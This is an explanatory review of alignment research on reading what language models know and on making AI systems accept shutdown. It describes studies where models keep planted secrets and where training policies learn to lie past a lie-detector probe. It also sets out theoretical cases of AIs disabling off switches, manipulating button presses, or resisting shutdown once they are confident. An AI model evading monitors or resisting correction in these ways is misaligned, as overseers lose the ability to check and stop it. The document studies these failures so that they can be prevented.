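Across five language models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. In another test, Burns and colleagues started the prompt with questions that had wrong answers. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the CCS probe on that model scored 82.1% before the change and 83.8% after. These results looked like a first step toward finding what a model knows when its output is wrong.

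But nothing in the formula refers to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can score as well as truth. For example, a probe could set *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and *p*⁺ = 0 and *p*⁻ = 1 for the rest. Both terms would then be zero for every question, which is the best possible score.

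The theorem leaves open which property a real probe will find, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. CCS did no better than chance at telling whether a review was positive, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice on whether the review was positive or negative, and the probes predicted her opinion. Two other unsupervised methods failed in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues expect that future methods will also have difficulty distinguishing what a model knows from what it predicts somebody else would believe, which is what ARC's human simulator reports.

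### Probes trained on correct answers

Supervised probes have done better. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In Bob's arithmetic, for example, the first digit of a sum is one too high, so 37 + 41 = 88. They trained probes only on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob.

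Such a probe could learn either to identify correct answers or to predict what the model will say, since these are the same with Alice. It mostly learned to identify correct answers. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, and still recovered 75% when trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones. CCS recovered 54% in the harder test, and only 15% when trained on all the prompts, including Bob's.

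This is the best evidence that the simple approach to the vault might work. But Bob's errors follow simple rules, and the models had just learned the right answers to the same kinds of questions. The probe also had to distinguish the truth from the model's output, whereas in the vault it would have to distinguish the truth from what a person would believe, which could be much harder.

### Models that keep secrets

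More recent experiments train models to hide something and test whether an investigator can find it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained each model to keep a secret (a word, an instruction it followed, or the user's gender) and deny it when asked. In two of the three cases, an AI auditor found the secret more than 90% of the time with methods such as starting the model's reply with "My secret is:" and letting it continue. Tools that read the activations helped less, partly because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, in which case the activations may not contain it.

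How researchers plant a secret also affects how easy it is to read. In an earlier draft of the study, researchers trained two kinds of model on the secret without any unrelated conversations. The models' activations were so biased toward the secret that the tools became "unrealistically effective" for the secret word.

Activation oracles are the closest thing so far to ARC's reporter. They are language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested them on the same three kinds of secret. The oracles identified the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool that reads activations, and the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4%. The oracles had never been trained on activations from models with planted secrets.

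Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that the oracles often invent details or give vague answers. An oracle can also answer by reconstructing the text the model was reading, without learning anything about the model's thinking. This makes oracles hard to evaluate, for much the same reason that the human simulator is hard to detect. Better training data and other changes helped, but Bauer and colleagues called the gains in capability marginal. A simple remedy for invented answers is to ask ten times and accept an answer only if at least eight replies agree. In a secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but it produced an answer in only 19.4% of cases. It also can't remove consistent errors, such as those of a human simulator, which would give the same wrong answer every time.

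Anthropic's natural language autoencoders learn without question-and-answer data. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The two train together to make the reconstruction accurate, and Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The agents outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. However, a description can carry enough information to rebuild an activation and still contain false statements.

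On a broader test, *AuditBench* (2026), the benefit depended on how the models had acquired their hidden behavior. Tools that read activations raised an AI investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for one group of models, which had learned the behavior from synthetic documents, but made almost no difference for another group. The most successful tools used only the models' inputs and outputs. All of the hidden behaviors were planted, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the tools would help as much with behavior that arises naturally.

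### When training uses the readout

So far, the readout has been used only for observation. ARC's plan is to use it to choose actions and train another AI, which would give an AI a way to benefit from the readout's mistakes.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a lie detector helps label training data. They used about 65,000 pairs of answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an AI whether anything unusual has happened, and the AI has a log showing that the company's app recommended unsuitable content to children. They trained the detector, a probe on a small Llama model, on 5% of the examples. Simulated raters gave truthful answers a reward of 1, detected lies −1, and undetected lies 2.

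If the detector catches a lie with probability *t*, the lie earns on average

2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*,

which is more than the truth earns only if *t* is below one third. Depending on its threshold, the detector caught between about 35% and 99.8% of the lies in the data, so the average lie rarely paid. But a policy doesn't have to tell average lies. If it finds a kind that the detector catches only 10% of the time, it earns 1.7. This is overoptimization, with the detector as part of the proxy.

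Some policies trained with reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries out its own answers, lied more than 85% of the time. Others became honest, either because the detector caught enough lies or because a strong KL penalty kept the policy close to where it started. Cundy and Gleave also tried direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of answers and explores much less. With realistic detectors, policies trained this way lied less than 25% of the time.

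The detector's accuracy on the original model was therefore not enough to determine whether training with it would produce honesty, which also depended on how freely the policy could explore and how far it could move from that model. The result transferred in some conditions and reversed in others.

The simulated raters chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time, which made the test harsh. It was milder in another respect, because the detector labeled the data only once, before reinforcement learning began, using the original model's activations. The policy could therefore evade the detector by changing what it said, but not by changing how it represented a lie internally. A detector that reads the policy's own activations during training would have to withstand both kinds of evasion.

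Retarget the Search has a related problem even without further training of the AI. A powerful search for whatever best fits an internal concept may find cases that fit the concept but lack the thing it stands for, just as Turner's diamond-making AI would look for plans that trick its grader.

### What a sufficient readout would have to do

Wentworth's plan was too vague for later work to fulfill. It requires a place in the network where developers can write in a new goal, but Wentworth didn't specify how accurate the target concept must be or how to confirm that developers had found the right one. Even the meaning of "search" was so unclear that Wentworth later added a note saying many readers had been confused and wrote a second post to explain it. The tools of 2025 and 2026 produce scores and descriptions, which are useful for investigating a model but aren't what the plan requires. The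 plan's central claim has been tested only in toy experiments.

ARC was more careful. It required a solution to produce an AI that costs about as much to train as the original, runs about as fast, does the original task about as well, and never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. ARC left the meaning of "knows" to human judgment, reasoning that every proposal so far had failed in cases where nobody would dispute what the AI knew. That leaves the requirement too imprecise to certify a good proposal, though it can still rule out a bad one.

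Experimenters have mostly measured how often a readout is right about typical cases with a known answer, which is easier. In the vault, the AI picks its plan from many candidates. Suppose 10,000 of them would look good on camera but lose the diamond, and the reporter wrongly approves 1% of those. About 100 bad plans then pass, and the AI may well choose one. If no single mistake could do much harm, as work on low-stakes alignment assumes, people could notice the loss and retrain the reporter. Otherwise, developers need to know the error rate among the plans the AI would choose, which a test on typical cases can't measure.

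## Deference to an off switch when the AI's beliefs are assumed sound

Developers who can't check what goal an AI has, or reliably set that goal, will want to be able to switch the AI off. But an AI with almost any goal has a reason to prevent that, since it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating people.

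Leaving an AI uncertain about its goal might make it corrigible. If it wants to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is, it can treat the human's decision to switch it off as evidence that it was about to do something harmful. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) worked out when this reasoning holds.

### Act, switch off or wait

In the game, an AI is considering an action worth *U* to a human. The human knows *U*, but the AI only has a probability for each value *U* could take. The AI chooses among three options to get the human as much value as possible. E[ ] stands for the average over the AI's beliefs.

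| The AI's choice | What happens | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act without permission, disabling the off switch if necessary | The action goes ahead | E[*U*] |
| Switch itself off | Nothing | 0 |
| Announce the action and wait | The human allows it or switches the AI off | E[max(*U*, 0)] |

The last entry assumes a rational human, who allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative. The outcome is then worth *U* or 0, whichever is greater.

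The proof that waiting is never worse takes two lines. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least *U* and at least 0. The same must be true of the averages, so E[max(*U*, 0)] is at least E[*U*] and at least 0. The advantage of waiting over acting is

E[max(*U*, 0)] − E[*U*] = E[max(−*U*, 0)],

which is the average harm that the human would prevent. It is positive whenever the AI thinks the action has any chance of being harmful.

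Suppose the AI believes that *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human blocks the action if *U* is −10. The AI therefore prefers to wait and leave the switch alone, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

This works only because the human's decision depends on *U*. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, waiting would yield an average of half of 2, which is worse than acting. An AI that saw the human as a source of random interruptions would have the same reason to disable the switch.

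The proof assumes that the AI aims at the human's benefit and loses nothing by asking. It also assumes that the human decides rationally, knows *U*, and is the AI's only source of information about it. Finally, it assumes that the AI's beliefs are sound, meaning that the AI gives the truth some probability and understands how the human's decisions relate to *U*. The inequality holds for any beliefs, but an AI that is wrongly certain that *U* is positive expects to gain nothing by waiting.

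### When the human makes mistakes

If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting in the example yields

0.6 × 10(1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10*e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than the 2 from acting as long as *e* is below 0.4. Above that, an AI that wants the best for the human will bypass them. So the human doesn't have to be perfect, but the limit of 0.4 belongs to this example. If an action brings a gain *G* with probability *p* and a loss *L* otherwise, waiting beats acting when

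*e* < (1 − *p*)*L* / (*pG* + (1 − *p*)*L*).

When the gain and the loss are equal, the limit is 1 − *p*. An AI that is 90% confident defers to a human who errs up to 10% of the time, and one that is 99% confident defers to a human who errs up to 1% of the time. An AI that is certain defers only to a human who never errs. Sometimes we would want an AI not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't show the child a big red off switch.

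They also studied a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the AI's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

σ²*s* − |μ|*c*,

where *c* is the chance that the human overrules the AI's best guess and *s* is how steeply, on average, the human's chance of allowing an action rises with its value. The second term is what the AI would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. More uncertainty usually strengthens the incentive, but developers can't simply make the AI as uncertain as possible. In simulations, the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty cost more when it had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms the basic pattern in a version where the human signals their preferences to the AI: with a fallible human,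 the AI defers only if it is uncertain.

Even a small chance that a person's answer is misleading can be enough for an AI to do better by acting without asking. In Neth (2025), *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, an AI assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once yields 40 on average, and asking first yields 40.5 if her answer is reliable. But the assistant might mishear her, or she might be deceiving herself about what she wants. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, the assistant does better to book without asking.

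Deferring to Alice also differs from learning from her. At an error rate of 2%, the assistant would still be willing to hear her answer if it could then decide for itself, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth concludes that the off-switch game doesn't solve the problem it was designed for. The game was meant to spare developers from specifying a correct reward, but they now have to specify the AI's prior, meaning its beliefs before it sees any evidence, which is presumably just as hard. Neth adds that an AI may even turn down free information if it gives extra weight to worst cases or isn't certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly.

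A larger possible loss can also raise the limit. Suppose an AI thinks an action will gain 10 with probability 99.5% and lose 1,000 otherwise. By the formula above, it should wait unless the human errs more than 33% of the time. If the possible loss were only 10, the limit would be 0.5%. This supports Thorstad's argument in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that a request to shut down is credible evidence of a possible catastrophe, so many AIs would prefer to stop. Thorstad says anyone who expects an AI to resist in such cases has to explain why it would be so confused about human preferences, or care so little about them. A programming error is one possible explanation.

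### A sign error in the reward

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined AIs that are uncertain about the wrong thing. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which an AI tries to maximize a reward that only the human knows.) In Carey's game, the AI chooses between a safe path, which is always worth 1 to the human, and a risky path, which is worth

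2 − 52θ.

The number θ describes the human's preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky path is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ, and the AI can learn about it from the human's orders.

There is a 90% chance that the programmers entered the formula correctly and a 10% chance that they made a sign error and entered 2 + 52θ. An AI with the error values the risky path at 2 or 54, depending on θ. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky path whatever it believes about θ. The human can order it not to, but the order only gives it information about θ, and it treats the formula as certain.

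The formula is wrong and θ is 1 with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. The human then loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, so the human loses on average whatever they order.

Carey then added a point on the risky path where the human can order a shutdown. Shutting down is worth 0. This doesn't help if the AI decides for itself whether to obey, since it expects to gain at least 2 by continuing. But if the programmers hard-code the AI to stop on command, the human can order it to take the safe path, and order a shutdown if it takes the risky one anyway. A working AI then gets 1 and a faulty one gets 0, for an average of 0.9.

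The hard-coded stop fails if the AI can avoid the place where the stop works. Carey's AI knows that people occasionally give the wrong order, so it expects that the stop could reduce its reward by accident. A faulty AI avoids that place, which brings back the 5% chance of losing 50. Carey also tried rewarding the AI for shutting down, including through utility indifference, which compensates it for the reward it gives up, but found no satisfactory version.

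The numbers are invented, and the average depends heavily on them. If the chance of a sign error were 1% instead of 10%, the human could expect to gain about 1.2 from the original game, even with no way to stop the AI. But a faulty AI would still ignore the human, and a shutdown mechanism is meant for the rare cases in which something else has gone wrong. Carey argues that a wrong prior or a wrong discount rate could cause similar failures.

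### An AI that has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the AI can learn about *U* only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because an AI with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −10, suppose the AI can find out *U* for itself, but doing so lowers its payoff by *c*. Its expected payoff is then 6 − *c*, compared with 6 − 10*e* if it waits for a human who errs with probability *e*. It still prefers to wait for a human who never errs, but if the human errs 10% of the time, it will bypass them whenever *c* is less than 1.

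Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection to making AIs corrigible through uncertainty. In its example, an AI is considering three utility functions (rules for scoring outcomes) and has started to pursue the first. When it sees its programmers approach the off switch, it infers that the first is wrong and now considers the other two equally likely. It also believes that the programmers will act on the right one if it shuts down.

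Suppose, using invented numbers, that a compromise between the two utility functions would score 50 by the right one, while people working without the AI would score 60. Shutting down is better than compromising. But the AI could instead avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that one. If this would score 90, the AI should resist. Once it has learned everything it can, nothing the programmers do will tell it anything new, so it will have no reason to defer to them. An AI that foresees this already has a reason to resist shutdown.

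The obvious fix, making the AI believe that it can't learn the right function by watching people, removes its reason to defer, because it must then also believe that their behavior, including their use of the off switch, is little evidence of which function is right. Uncertainty that no observation could resolve doesn't help either. Once the AI has learned what it can, it will average over the remaining possibilities and behave as though it had a single fixed goal.

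How serious the objection is depends on what values the AI would eventually attribute to people. If it would learn what they really value, resisting shutdown could serve them well, and Arbital accepts that developers would then have reduced the alignment problem to building that AI. The objection matters if the AI would settle on something else, and nobody knows how to rule that out, since behavior alone isn't enough to determine a person's values. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. This AI is uncertain about the color, so it has a reason to ask about that, but no reason to ask whether people want the paperclips.

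The paperclip AI and Carey's faulty AI have the same defect, which is that the truth isn't among the possibilities they consider. Arbital's objection adds that an AI can stop deferring as it learns. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) reports this effect in simulations of an AI that receives a series of orders and infers the human's preferences from them. The AI obeyed less and less often, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. This was the ideal outcome, because the AI's model of the human was correct. With a wrong model, the same loss of obedience would leave people least able to correct the AI when it was most confident. Deference based on uncertainty could still be a useful temporary protection while the AI has a lot left to learn.

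### A human who sees less than the AI

Powerful AIs will often know things their human supervisors don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that an AI may then have a reason to disable its off switch, even if the human is perfectly rational and both want exactly the same thing.

In their main example, an AI helps somebody delete files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The code for deleting the files is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. Running the code has these payoffs:

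| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the person has to decide without knowing what kind of code it is. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the person refuses and gets 0. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so the person agrees. The average across the two versions is (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

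They can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. With modern code, a person on version 1.0 refuses and gets 0, while a person on version 2.0 agrees and gets 5, for an average of 2.5. The overall average rises to 1.75, and no other plan does as well. Under the best plan, therefore, the AI bypasses the off switch half the time.

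This plan is the best one because the AI can't explain what it knows. If it could tell the person which code it had, the person would run the code only when it matched the operating system. The AI would then always wait, and the average would be (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues proved in general that the AI can always wait if it can report everything it has observed.

Partial improvements can make the AI wait less often, though. In some games, this happens when the human gets more information, when the AI gets less, or when the AI can send one more message. In a variant of the file example with three operating systems, the AI always waits when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When the human sees the full number, the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the AI runs one of the two kinds of code without asking.

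Bypassing the switch gives the human a higher payoff here, but Garber and colleagues argue that it could still be harmful, because a payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about. A person who sees less than the AI will also have trouble telling a helpful bypass from a harmful one. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such situations come up in practice.

### Which errors reverse the incentive

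Waiting is better than acting when the AI expects the harm the human would prevent to exceed the benefit the human would block by mistake. Both quantities depend on the AI's beliefs, so errors in those beliefs can damage the result more than the human's errors can.

If the human errs occasionally, the AI still defers as long as the error rate is low enough, and how low it must be depends on the AI's confidence and on the stakes. If a faulty formula convinces the AI that the action can't be harmful, it sees no harm for the human to prevent, so even a tiny chance of human error stops it from deferring. An AI gradually approaches the same point as it learns more. When the human knows less than the AI, the AI may defer after some observations but not others.

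Unlike in the original game, the human doesn't have to know *U*, or even much about the situation, for the result to hold. Garber and colleagues proved that as long as the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always wait without loss. Unfortunately, this is the condition a highly capable AI is most likely to violate.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a version with a long series of decisions. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. Overman and Bayati proved that when the AI benefits from asking less often, the human can't be worse off. The proof requires that asking lower the AI's payoff. It also requires that whenever either player changes strategy, that player's payoff change by the same amount as a single function that both players share. Two language models that learned to play these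 roles committed fewer safety violations in tasks that involved using software tools. Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as specifications for designers to meet. A sign error in the AI's reward would presumably violate the second condition, so this guarantee also depends on the part of the system that Carey assumed might be wrong.

Real systems may not reason like the AI in these games. Neth points out that nothing in the transformer, the network design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximizing expected utility. Tests of whether language models accept shutdown are therefore weak evidence about the theorem.

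### Broader uncertainty or a simpler switch

If the danger is that an AI might be certain of something false, developers could try to make it uncertain about more things. Milli and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Russell, found some support for this. In their simulations, an AI whose model left out something the human cared about obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than an AI that simply followed orders. An AI whose model included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that followed orders. They concluded that developers should err on the side of a more complex model.

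They also proposed a way for the AI to detect that its model is missing something. The AI obeys every order for an initial period (ten orders in the simulations) and checks whether its model can make sense of each one. If too many orders look wrong under every set of preferences it can represent, it concludes that its model is inadequate and keeps obeying. This worked well in the simulations. It relied on a simple inference method that fits the AI's estimate of the human's preferences to the orders and ignores its prior. That method isn't optimal, but it also prevents a wrong assumption about the human's reliability from changing what the AI does.

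Carey replied that this check uses the model it is meant to test. Suppose a programming error makes the AI treat a good action and a bad one as the same action. During the trial period, the human repeatedly orders the good one. As far as the AI can tell, it predicts every order correctly, so it concludes that its model is fine. It then stops deferring and takes the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the AI will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

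Carey argues more broadly that a shutdown mechanism is a last resort, so it should depend on as few correct components as possible. In the off-switch game, it depends on the AI's prior, its reward formula, and how it classifies actions and updates its beliefs. If a system had 20 such components, each with an independent 95% chance of being correct, all of them would be correct only 36% of the time, while a mechanism that relied on just one would work 95% of the time. Real components differ in importance and their errors aren't independent, but the comparison explains why Carey wanted a small, separate shutdown module whose code people could verify rigorously.

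This is convincing as an argument about last resorts. Broader uncertainty can still make an AI more cautious in ordinary use, and developers can combine it with a small module. But a small module isn't enough by itself. Carey required that it be able to override the AI's actions, that the AI have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it, and that the AI have some small incentive to keep it. These conditions should hold even if much of the rest of the system is wrong. Carey thought such a system was quite feasible to describe but did not construct one. The detour in the sign-error game suggests that the hardest part is removing the AI's incentive to avoid the module, because that incentive comes from the same faulty reward that makes the module necessary.

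## Shutdown buttons when the goal and the stop signal are taken as given

Carey wanted a shutdown module that an AI has no incentive to avoid. Two years earlier, in *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had tried to remove that incentive by writing the AI's utility function themselves. In their model, the AI acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts again. They assumed that the programmers can write two utility functions, *U*ₙ for normal operation and *U*ₛ for shutting down, and that the AI always knows whether somebody has pressed the button. The programmers want a button because *U*ₙ may be flawed.

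They looked for a way to combine the two functions that would meet five conditions:

1. The AI shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get somebody else to.
4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues meant this as a small model of correction in general, not as a design for real machines.

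### Balancing two utility functions

The obvious design gives the AI its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward *c* for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal operation is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50%. The AI then expects 5 + 0.5*c*. At a cost of 1, it could deceive the programmers and reduce the chance of a press to 10%, which would give it

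0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c* = 8.1 + 0.1*c*.

This is better for the AI whenever *c* is below 7.75. At the same cost, it could provoke them and raise the chance to 90%, which is better whenever *c* is above 10.25. Only values in between are safe. If manipulation costs 0.1 instead of 1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. The AI's prospects also change as it works. If it wins the lottery, it has more to lose from a press, and a reward that was balanced becomes too low.

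Stuart Armstrong had proposed a reward that adjusts itself. In the scenario of Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, somebody sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, unless it didn't care whether the detonator went off. Soares and colleagues adapted the idea. If nobody presses the button, the AI gets *U*ₙ. If somebody does, it gets *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*), where *a* is its first action and

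*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press, *a*].

The first term gives the AI the utility it would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The AI's expected total is therefore E[*U*ₙ | no press, *a*] whether or not the button is pressed. Changing the chance of a press gains it nothing, so it won't give up even a little utility to do so. By the time it chooses its second action, *f*(*a*) is fixed, so it maximizes *U*ₛ by shutting down.

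### Where indifference fails

Soares and colleagues found two serious failures in this design. The first is that *U*ₛ cancels out of the AI's expectations when it chooses its first action. Suppose the AI is writing software to control construction machinery and could make the machines stop when somebody presses the button. If this takes any effort, the AI won't do it, even if *U*ₛ heavily penalizes machines that keep running, because *f* offsets the penalty. The design therefore violates the fourth condition.

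The second failure is that the AI acts as though nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then "no press" implies heads, and E[*U*ₙ | no press] rises to 10, so the AI builds the arm. An AI that can't reach its button might commit to doing something destructive whenever things go badly, so that people will press the button.

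They thought the second failure might be fixable if the AI reasoned about what its actions cause rather than what the absence of a press would indicate. The first looked harder to fix because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. Armstrong's version avoids the first failure but makes the AI act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

Soares and colleagues also called it unrealistic to assume that programmers can write *U*ₛ. If an AI is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, while taking the building down safely could require parts of the AI to keep running for days.

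The design fails even under generous assumptions, so a vaguer goal or a less certain stop signal shouldn't make it work. The main reservation is that the model assumes a perfect maximizer, which will find the arm trick if it exists, while a weaker system might not.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved that the problem isn't specific to one formula. His first theorem, as Thorstad presents it, covers any agent that meets six conditions. Most are standard requirements of rational choice, such as transitive preferences. The last is that the agent cares only about what happens after any tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Such an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why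 AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, summarize a second result, that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes in its account of the theorems that patience can strengthen the incentive to prevent or cause a press.

Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's requests would not be indifferent between obeying a request and evading it, so it would violate the last condition. Thornley thinks it would be hard to train a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown, partly because what counts as resisting depends on what people want. For example, an agent could avoid shutdown by satisfying its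 user or by manipulating them, and only the manipulation would count as resisting.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) instead drops the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent that wants paperclips prefers more of them to fewer when both lives are equally long. It has no preference between lives of different lengths, however many paperclips each would produce, and chooses between them at random.

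People often have such gaps. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint chocolate chip, but still prefer mint chocolate chip to plain mint. Assigning a single number to each flavor can't represent these preferences.

From POST and some conditions that competent agents should meet anyway, Thornley derives *neutrality*: the agent never pays a cost to make one length more likely than another. In Thornley's example, a paperclip maker can allow shutdown, or it can give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely:

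| | Shut down after one step | Shut down after two steps | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options within each column and allows shutdown, because doing so yields one more paperclip in both columns. It acts as if it can't change the chance of a button press, whereas the agent of Soares and colleagues acts as if a press were impossible. The neutral agent can therefore still prepare for being shut down.

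The guarantee applies only if the agent would have to give up something it values to resist shutdown. It also depends on the shutdown working when the agent doesn't interfere. If the agent builds other agents, the guarantee doesn't ensure that they will accept shutdown. But a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to hide that it was building them, so people might notice in time.

Thorstad's main complaint is that neutrality makes agents less useful. In one example, an agent collects coins for two steps but can press a button to get three more steps. A neutral agent chooses between the short and long games at random, however many coins the long one offers. Thorstad compares this to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not having paid. Thornley had anticipated this kind of comparison and replied that such reasoning is a mistake only for somebody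 who prefers one outcome to the other, as the tax dodger prefers to stay out of jail. A POST agent has no such preference between the short and long games. This reply defends the agent's consistency, but its user may well prefer the game with more coins.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) trained simple agents to behave this way in small grid worlds. The agents earn less if they repeatedly choose the same length and can't remember their earlier choices, so they do best by choosing at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural-network agents and two language models. The neural-network agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than conventionally trained ones, depending on the training algorithm. But this score compares an agent with the best possible performance for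 the length it ends up with, so the coins it loses by stopping early don't count.

The language models also faced a setting unlike their training, in which they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Training reduced their average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. A neutral agent would never pay, so these models are still far from what the theorem describes. However, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that the share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama.

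### Ranking safety above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) keeps utility maximization but divides the utility into five components. In order of priority, they reward the AI for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The AI maximizes their weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that lower-priority components can't outweigh higher-priority ones.

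For example, suppose the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, which satisfy Nayebi's conditions if irreversible actions get the full penalty. Waiting earns 7 and acting without permission earns −7, a difference of 14. Truthfulness can change the total by at most 8, caution by 3 and the task by 2, or 13 combined, so the AI waits whatever it believes about the task or the human. This removes the incentive to bypass a human who knows less than the AI, which Garber and colleagues had found.

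But the designer has to know how much the task can be worth. If it can be worth anything from −10 to 10, the AI could gain 20 by acting without permission and lose only 14. Benavoli and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the shutdown instruction strict priority, so that no amount of task value can outweigh it. They also point out that people want an AI to shut down only when they have told it to, and that this kind of dependence is hard to learn from preference data.

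Nayebi's proofs also assume that the human's answer reaches the AI as a clear "on" or "off". The truthfulness component needs a formal language in which every statement is definitely true or false. The guarantee that people benefit holds only if the human switches the AI off whenever they expect it to do harm. In practice, Nayebi would hard-code the five components and their weights.

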